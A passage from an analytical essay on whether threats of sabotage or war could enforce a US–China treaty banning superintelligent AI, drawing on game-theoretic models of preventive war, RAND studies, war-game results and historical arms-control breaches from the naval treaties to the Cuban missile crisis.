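Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the earlier illustration, a strike was the safer choice for China only because being defenceless was as bad as nuclear war. If it is only a quarter as bad, a 60% chance of ending up defenceless is as bad as a 15% chance of war. That is less than the 20% risk from striking, so China should wait.

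Great powers have sometimes accepted major losses of power without going to war. Soviet leaders let their Eastern European allies go in 1989 and saw their own state dissolve in 1991, though they had thousands of nuclear weapons. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building atomic or hydrogen bombs. But the political scientist Graham Allison studied 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war.

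The Soviet collapse is the most striking case, but it came largely from within, and Moscow's nuclear weapons still protected it from invasion afterwards. Unlike leaders facing a rival close to building ASI, Soviet leaders never had to choose between attacking by a certain date and losing that protection. The case shows that the rulers of a nuclear power may give up an empire without fighting their main rival, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they expected to become defenceless.

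Leaders might also doubt that they would become defenceless. Delaney thinks even an attack aided by ASI could leave dozens of nuclear warheads ready to launch. The United States might find that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth it. Stokes's report argues that neither country would gain global hegemony automatically by reaching AGI first, since it would still have to turn the technology into economic and military power. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says uncertainty could make preventive action more tempting to leaders, or discourage them from taking big risks while the danger is still unclear.

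A government can also prepare to live with a rival's lead. RAND has proposed an "AGI Rideout" strategy for the United States, which would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. That could make a crisis less dangerous, but a government considering cheating on the treaty would also see that the United States may have less need to strike.

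A state could also avoid both war and subordination by stealing its rival's AI, an option Katzke and Futerman also consider. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though it might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run the model on. The United States could also steal a Chinese model, and Stokes's report advises it to prepare to reverse-engineer or otherwise obtain China's AGI if China builds AGI first.

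A reader commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. That may be true in a race, but under a treaty against ASI, theft would leave two governments with a forbidden system instead of one, and either could lose control of it. A state that expects its rival to steal the technology instead of attacking has less reason to fear war, though it would also expect its supremacy to end sooner.

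### Making the threat more believable

A government could start by stating its policy. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States combine a detailed, mostly secret plan for its own officials with a shorter and deliberately less specific public statement. The proposal concerns theft of American AI and attacks on it, but a treaty member could prepare for breaches in the same way. If Schelling is right, the public statement should be vague only up to a point. A government gains from admitting that a crisis could escape its control, but if it sounds unsure whether it wants to act at all, it will seem to be bluffing. Stating the policy is also risky. Backing down after announcing a response would weaken other American promises, including those to allies, so a president may feel obliged to act on doubtful evidence.

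Governments could also prepare the means to respond. Delaney suggests contingency plans so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival's project. Rehearsing a cyberattack, or buying missiles that can reach a buried data centre, would show that a government was serious enough about its threat to spend money on it. Scholars call this a sunk cost, because the money is gone whether or not the government ever acts. A public vow "ties hands" because it makes backing down later more damaging. Sunk costs are the weaker signal here, since a government that owns the missiles still has just as much reason to fear nuclear retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* studies the same kinds of signal for the opposite purpose, reassuring rivals that a country won't abuse powerful AI, and a government would struggle to send both messages at once.

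A threat to take a smaller first step is easier to believe than a threat of war, and Delaney notes that starting low on the escalation ladder also leaves time to negotiate. But the government would lose some surprise, because engineers who discover a cyberattack can fix the weakness it used. Stopping after the first step could also do harm by showing the cheat exactly how far its rival was prepared to go.

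A broad coalition might raise r the most. Suppose five countries could respond to a breach, and the cheat sees a 15% chance that each would. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one responds is about 56%. But allies rarely decide independently, and if the other four would act only if the United States did, the chance is still 15%. Few countries could reach a well-defended data centre in China or the United States. For the other members' support to matter, the leading members would have to share intelligence and weapons with them, and accept that an ally might start a war they didn't want.

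## Whether the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent

A government that has rehearsed an attack on a rival's data centre can carry it out just as easily if it mistakenly believes the rival has broken the treaty. Fear can also push governments towards war, because a state that expects to be defenceless next year has a reason to fight now. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, meaning one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger when no attack by the rival is imminent.

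### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each country 10. Fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

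Fearon's first explanation is that governments can misjudge their chances of winning. If both countries thought they had a 65% chance, each would insist on at least 55 of the 100, and no division could satisfy both. They can't easily correct the mistake by talking, because a weak country has reason to claim to be strong, and a strong one may not want to reveal its best weapons.

AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

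Fearon's other main explanation is that a country may be unable to commit to a deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this explanation and shows that a rapid shift in power can cause war even between countries that know everything about each other.

Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and that from next year one country's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 90%. If the declining country fought next year, it would have a 10% chance of winning the remaining 90. That is worth 9, less than the 10 that fighting would cost it, so its rival could demand everything. The most the rising country can hand over before then is this year's 10, so the declining country gets at most 10 from peace. Attacking now gives it a 50% chance of winning 100, which is worth 40 after subtracting the cost of war, so it attacks.

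Both countries would be better off sharing the territory equally for all ten years, which would give each of them 50. The rising country would gladly promise this today, but next year nothing would make it keep the promise.

The result depends on how much damage war would do. In this example, the declining country would accept its decline if war did it more than 40 in damage, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than most territory is worth. But decline could also mean the end of the government. Suppose being at the rival's mercy would lower the value of peace by a further 60, from 10 to −50. War carries an even chance of the same fate, so it is worth 20 minus the damage, and the government would fight any war that did it less than 70 in damage.

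### A promise about superintelligence

As Delaney pointed out, nobody could hold the United States to a promise not to overthrow foreign governments once it had a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives other reasons Chinese leaders might not believe such a promise. American behaviour today reveals little about how the country would behave with so much power. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The people in charge could also change their minds as domination came within reach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

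Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against them. The combined risk is 10%, and American policies that halved the last probability would cut the combined risk to 5%. Fearon himself doubts that ASI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, the shift in power might never be large enough to justify a war.

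### When a treaty removes the motive

If both countries keep a ban on ASI, neither is about to become much stronger through AI, so neither has this reason to attack. Nor does either have to promise to use its supremacy gently, because neither acquires it. This is an advantage of a treaty over a race, but only if each country knows that the other is complying. If one suspects the other of cheating, it again has this reason to attack, and it has no ASI project of its own to fall back on.

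How sure would a government have to be before it attacked? In the earlier example, it would lose 100 if a breach succeeded and 1,000 in a nuclear war, and a response had an even chance of stopping the project. That example assumed the breach was real. Now let s be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating, and w the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. Waiting costs the government 100s on average, and attacking costs 1,000w + 50s(1 − w). Attacking is better when

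s > 20w / (1 + w).

If w is 1%, the government should attack once it thinks there is about a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, even though it would believe the rival was probably innocent. If w is 2%, the threshold rises to about 39%. So the safer sabotage seems, the less evidence a government needs to justify it, and the more often it will attack by mistake. A careful government would want stronger evidence, because the calculation ignores the damage that attacking an innocent country would do to the treaty.

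Suspicion can also reinforce itself. An innocent country that expects an attack might scatter its chips, fortify its data centres and turn inspectors away, all of which would look like cheating. Schelling illustrated the general problem with an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar at night. Both may want the burglar to leave without a fight, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

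### How false alarms add up

A small risk from each false alarm can become a large one over the life of a treaty. In the previous section's example, a cheat held back if it saw more than about a 2.5% chance that discovery would lead to nuclear war. Suppose a false alarm carries the same 2.5% risk, since a government that takes an alarm for a real breach will respond in the same way. Two countries watch each other, and neither ever cheats. The chance of at least one nuclear war by mistake is then:

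| Chance of a false alarm, per country per year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 14% | 26% | 53% |

The 10% and 30% rates come from the earlier example of analysts watching for a breach. The more suspicious analysts missed fewer real breaches, but over 20 years they would raise the chance of an accidental war from about 10% to 26%. A threat barely frightening enough to deter cheating could therefore be very dangerous to two countries that never intended to cheat.

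Inspections could greatly reduce this danger. If they cleared up nine in ten false alarms before a crisis began, the 20-year risk at the 10% rate would fall from about 10% to 1%. This is a strong argument against letting an accused power veto inspections, which MIRI's draft would allow.

The table assumes that every alarm is equally dangerous and that governments learn nothing from earlier mistakes. The nuclear record is more encouraging. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack many times, and none of those reports led to a launch. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The risk per alarm may have been well below 2.5%, though luck may also have helped prevent a launch.

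Everyone knows within about half an hour that a missile warning was false, because nothing lands, but a false suspicion that a rival has hidden an AI data centre could last for months. Failing to find one wouldn't prove that none existed. The extra time is useful if governments use it for inspections and talks, but they could also use it to prepare an attack.

### When RAND's researchers expect an attack

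The most direct study of the question is a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

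Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four things on which the RAND framework depends:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

According to the framework, leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country to get AGI will keep its lead. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, governments have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

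Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack. Katzke and Futerman's treaty has the same problem. It works only if political leaders understand what ASI could do, but that understanding would also make a suspected breach look worth a war.

If every country complied with a treaty, none would have a monopoly to defend, which would remove the more likely motive for attack in the RAND scenarios. But a country that cheated successfully would be the only one with the technology. It might then attack the others to stop them from restarting their own projects, and it might have less to fear from retaliation.

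The RAND paper suggests making attacks harder by dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity. This is sensible for a country that fears attack, but it conflicts with using the threat of attack to enforce a treaty. Under the MAIM proposal, countries would not fortify their data centres, and under MIRI's draft, they would gather chips into declared sites, partly so that others can disable them. Hardening data centres gives a frightened rival less reason to think an attack would succeed, but it also protects a government that is cheating.

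Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, are more worried about a policy of threatening such attacks. In a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, they warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a government to attack too early. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious point at which to attack.

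The three doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't launch its weapons keeps its cities, while one that attacks will probably lose them. A country threatened with sabotage may lose its programme whether it stops or carries on, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives. Its rivals would then have to attack or let it continue.

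The objection is weaker under a treaty, since the other side holds back in return when a country gives up ASI. But the objection about intelligence is just as strong, because a government would still have to decide whether to risk war without clear evidence of what the other side was doing.

### What happens in war games

Role-playing games provide some evidence of how people behave when a rival is about to win. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team divides its AI research effort among projects and takes up to two other actions, such as recruiting scientists or launching a cyberattack. Teams commit to their moves without seeing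 the others' and can keep their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced level of AI, but they don't say how many. Their example is a joint cyberattack by China and Tencent on Google's parent company, Alphabet, so an attack doesn't necessarily mean a war. But players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan and led China to seize the island's chip factories.

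Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with large AI resources cheated, and some of these breaches ended in cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes of the game.

The facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran more games. They concluded that a country close to losing the race would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty had already guaranteed its autonomy. They also noticed that military build-ups were sometimes less destabilising than the growth of cyber power, perhaps because players could see the build-ups.

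Games like these can reveal routes to war that a payoff table leaves out. For example, a successful theft in the final turn can suddenly put two sides level and make both rush. But the games can't show how likely a war is. Players lose nothing if the world ends, and a team that attacks in the last turn never faces the consequences. The game is also built around a race. The three facilitators helped design it, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players were Americans or Europeans, who were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. The high rate of cheating should worry supporters of a treaty, but it comes from very few games.

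### If only missiles can stop a project

Sabotage may become less effective as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that large AI projects could use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, and that better surveillance could keep saboteurs out. They add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. They therefore fear a standoff that depends on missiles alone.

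In one example, a country has started to hide its AI work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet. To keep its threat credible, the rival considers firing missiles at the site, at the risk of nuclear war.

By the formula above, a government should be very reluctant to do this. If a missile strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war and has a 50% chance of stopping the project, the government has to be about 95% sure that its rival is cheating. Few intelligence reports justify that much confidence, so a cheat might feel fairly safe. But if the strike has a 90% chance of stopping the project, the government needs to be only about 55% sure, and it could then attack a country that it thought had a 45% chance of being innocent. A missile strike would also be far harder to hide or deny than a cyberattack, which would put the victim under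 more pressure to retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence for this reason. An unrestrained race also makes nuclear war more likely, and they can't say which is riskier. They think deterrence could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but that a conflict would become quite plausible if the rivals never reduced their threats.

Rendall and colleagues have similar worries about a race. They doubt that either great power would attack the other over AI that still looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Governments that fear a disarming first strike may also act too quickly in a crisis, even if no such strike is possible, and military AI could leave them less time to think. A treaty against ASI wouldn't necessarily restrict military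 AI. It also wouldn't settle the dispute over Taiwan, and an alarm about a hidden data centre would be more dangerous during a crisis there.

### Would the danger exist anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer warnings about escalation as they answered the objection about poor visibility, by arguing that the danger comes from building ASI and would exist without MAIM. They also reject the complaint from Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are coercive, because they see trying to dominate every other country as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate, and they intend their escalation ladder to make that escalation less violent.

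The argument is less convincing when both sides are keeping the treaty. In that case nobody is building ASI, so the only motive to attack is a mistaken belief that somebody is. What governments have prepared partly determines how often that belief leads to an attack. A government with a ready-made strike plan can attack soon after it becomes suspicious, but having to go through an agreed sequence of questions, inspections and limited penalties first would slow it down.

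A government with no attack plans might avoid some mistaken attacks, because it would need longer to organise one. But if its leaders became convinced that a rival was months from ASI, they would have to choose between doing nothing and improvising an attack on a nuclear power.

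## What treaties between great powers show

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?". The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum, that a government will cheat despite the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

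Iklé was pessimistic about those consequences, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

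The mildest military response to cheating is to start doing what the treaty forbade, which puts both countries back where they would have been without it. Iklé thought this was a poor deterrent because the cheat gains if nobody notices and loses little if somebody does. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A stronger response is for the injured country to arm so heavily that the cheat ends up worse off than before, but voters would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous arms race. Even this is far milder than the war that Katzke and Futerman think would deter a state from building ASI.

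### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It also stopped them from building new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. According to *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (Hone, 1979), the treaty was meant to leave each country able to defend itself but too unsure of winning an attack to risk war.

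Fear of war helps explain the treaty's design, but the threat behind the negotiations was an arms race. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman writes that President Warren Harding planned for the Americans to talk sweetly to the other naval powers at first and, if that failed, to say "God damn you, it's a race!"

The same threat kept Japan in the system in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japanese admirals wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers but were offered little more than 60%. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi overruled them, partly because he thought Japan would lose an arms race. A gunman shot him a few weeks after Japan approved the treaty, and he died the next year. The treaty's opponents then pushed its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

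The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors and hardly needed them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Smaller violations were harder to see. Several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, for example, but the British Admiralty thought small excesses mattered little because it would notice a large one.

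Japan left the naval treaty system legally. It gave notice in December 1934, and the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He noted in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* that the limits would stay in force for two more years. Japan then demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and its delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 when the demand was refused. American and British leaders stayed calm because they were confident of winning a naval race. Congress had already approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft.

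The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons, with an "escalator clause" that let members build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. Early in 1938 the three countries asked Japan whether it was building larger ships, and Japan refused to answer. Washington had no fully convincing evidence, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), but it invoked the clause because of the refusal. In June the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They still underestimated Japan, which was secretly building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

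Nobody threatened Japan with war for leaving the naval treaties, but the arms race that followed helped cause a war. The Japanese navy estimated that its strength would fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. An American oil embargo made waiting even less attractive, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Matching a rival's weapons may therefore look like a peaceful penalty but still give the rival a reason to attack preventively.

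### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the model for MAIM's rule against shielding data centres, strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty for several reasons, including a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) presents Cold War arms control as part of a wider effort by both superpowers to prevent war.

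Under the treaty, new early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a radar ten storeys high near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, and was almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border.

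The radar was a clear violation but not an immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* explained that a missile defence would still need interceptors and other radars. Even with those, it might protect some missile silos but not cities. The worry was that once the Soviet Union had finished the radar, the slowest part to build, it could quickly add the rest.

The United States responded with accusations and diplomatic pressure. In January 1984 the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five provisions of arms control agreements and probably violating four more. The next year President Reagan said he might stop observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, as Kaplan (1985) reported in *RADAR SITE IN SIBERIA MOST CRITICAL PACT BREACH*. He exceeded one of those limits in 1986. Five years after the discovery, the Pentagon was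 still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Privately, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that it contradicted the treaty. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to keep the treaty for another nine or ten years. Washington wanted more and, according to Asia Times, made progress in other nuclear talks depend on the radar. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation and said the radar would be dismantled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He told the Soviet parliament that the radar had made Washington wary of signing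 new agreements.

This is probably the strongest evidence that patient pressure can work. The United States got the Soviet Union to reverse a major breach without threatening to bomb anything, but that took more than six years and depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted further agreements. A government that expected ASI to make it supreme would care much less about losing future treaties.

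The United States ended the ABM Treaty in 2002 by withdrawing, with six months' notice, to build missile defences. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another treaty on long-range weapons. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could still overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build.

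### Intermediate-range missiles, and the end of New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They had begun negotiating during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and each had good reason to distrust the other.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) thinks those doubts probably made the treaty possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign anything. But a new leader or political trouble in the rival country can make it less sure, and then a deal becomes worth the risk if inspections are strict enough. American officials couldn't tell whether Gorbachev really meant to cooperate, and Soviet officials wondered how Reagan's falling popularity would affect American policy. If Vaynman is right,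 supporters of an ASI treaty needn't wait until the US and China trust each other, because a change of leadership in either country might be enough to make a deal possible.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after the old missiles were gone. American officials say Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia the next year. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was just under 500 kilometres. It also said that American missile defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

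The United States responded to Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with protests, meetings of experts and sanctions on Russian companies, then withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Withdrawal did little to punish Russia, which already had its missile. It also suited Washington because China had never signed the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles in the forbidden range. Neither government treated the violation as a reason for war.

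The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

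At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to limiting their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). All three leaders understand what a nuclear war would do, but that has not been enough to produce a treaty. Katzke and Futerman hope that a shared understanding of superintelligence would be enough to produce one.

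### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, largely because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so it kept to the Biological Weapons Convention without needing a threat. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce go up to about 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax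 in wartime. He also said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too, and in a trust dilemma that belief is enough to make an agreement fail even when it is false.

The first major clue came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A few years later, American officials damaged their own credibility by claiming that the Soviet Union and its allies were using a toxin called "Yellow Rain" in Asia. Roberts writes that this left many allies doubting whether America could handle evidence reliably.

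Clear proof came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher complained to Gorbachev in private, because they were negotiating with him over German reunification and large cuts in weapons and didn't want to weaken him at home. Iklé had predicted this kind of restraint. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Later that year the three governments agreed on further visits. The effort faded within a few years, before foreign inspectors had seen the Russian military's own laboratories.

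The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The American response to the Soviet biological programme fits this well, and so do the years of talks before the United States left the INF Treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute fits less well, because the United States put the process at risk and got what it wanted.

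### Withdrawal and matching

In each of these cases, the injured country complained, held up other agreements, or left the treaty and built weapons of its own, but it did not attack to enforce the treaty.

| Breach or exit | From start to discovery | From discovery to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan leaves the naval treaties | None, since Japan gave notice | 2 years | The others build more and larger ships |
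| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years | 6 years | The Soviet Union agrees to dismantle it |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 16 years before clear proof | 3 years | Russia admits the programme |
| Russian intermediate-range missile | Several years | About 6 years | The United States withdraws and tests its own missile |

Great powers sometimes used force over a treaty when the other side was weak. French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. But when Hitler announced in March 1935 that Germany was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, nobody invaded. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% the size of Britain's. This record gives a government thinking of breaking an ASI treaty little reason to believe that a forceful response is more likely than not. In the opening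 example, when detection was poor, the cheat was deterred only if it believed that.

These treaties could still restrain governments because a short lead was worth little. Suppose a treaty saves each country 2 a year compared with an arms race, and would otherwise last another 20 years. A country that cheats gains 5 a year over complying until its rival catches up, then loses 2 a year because both are in an arms race. If catching up takes four years, the cheat gains 20 and then loses 32 over the remaining 16 years, so it does better by complying. The threat of the rival withdrawing and matching it would deter cheating as long as the rival could catch up within about 5.7 years. Four years of secret work on a radar, followed by a slow response, would not necessarily ruin such a treaty.

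Now suppose the lead becomes permanent unless the rival catches up in time. Even if supremacy is worth only the same 5 a year, the cheater gains 100 over 20 years. To deter cheating, the rival's chance of catching up in time would have to exceed 89%, or 96% if supremacy is worth 15 a year. Iklé's stronger penalty doesn't help much either, because a country can't outspend its rival for a decade if it loses the ability to compete within months.

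Coe and Vaynman's model supports this reasoning but adds that the more a successful breach would change the balance of power, the more closely others have to watch. In their example, a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero nuclear weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the limit is zero. By the same logic, a ban on ASI would need close monitoring because it is also a limit of zero.

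Perfect monitoring could still support a treaty, however great the temptation to cheat. If everyone saw a breach as soon as it began, a government that cheated would gain no more than it would by racing openly. Other governments could then enforce even a ban on ASI by withdrawing and matching the cheater's efforts, provided that governments accepted such intrusive inspections, which they seldom do. A government might also prefer an open race to a treaty if it expected to win.

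Arms control is rare. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some of these agreements were terms that winners imposed on losers. Coe and Vaynman study the arms races between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq. These races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

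Agreements between great powers tend to be temporary. The naval limits lasted almost 15 years, the ABM Treaty 30, the INF Treaty 31 and New START 15. Each ended after at least one government decided it would do better without the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, but it survived its first two decades partly because the United States didn't know how badly the Soviet Union was breaking it. The hidden germ weapons didn't threaten American nuclear forces, so the late discovery was alarming but not disastrous.

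### Cuba, where the threat was war

The closest precedent for enforcement by fear of war is the Cuban missile crisis, although no treaty or other agreement forbade the Soviet missiles. In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. Soviet officials assured Washington that they were sending only defensive weapons. In September, when the ships were already sailing, President John F. Kennedy warned publicly that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. Khrushchev seems to have expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place.

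An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted an airstrike followed by an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and said that if any missile was fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas, the United States would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, American bombers went on high alert and troops gathered for an invasion.

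The two leaders settled the crisis on 28 October. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's brother Robert had also told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. They were gone by the following April, but the American public didn't learn of the concession for years. Without it, Khrushchev might have held out longer.

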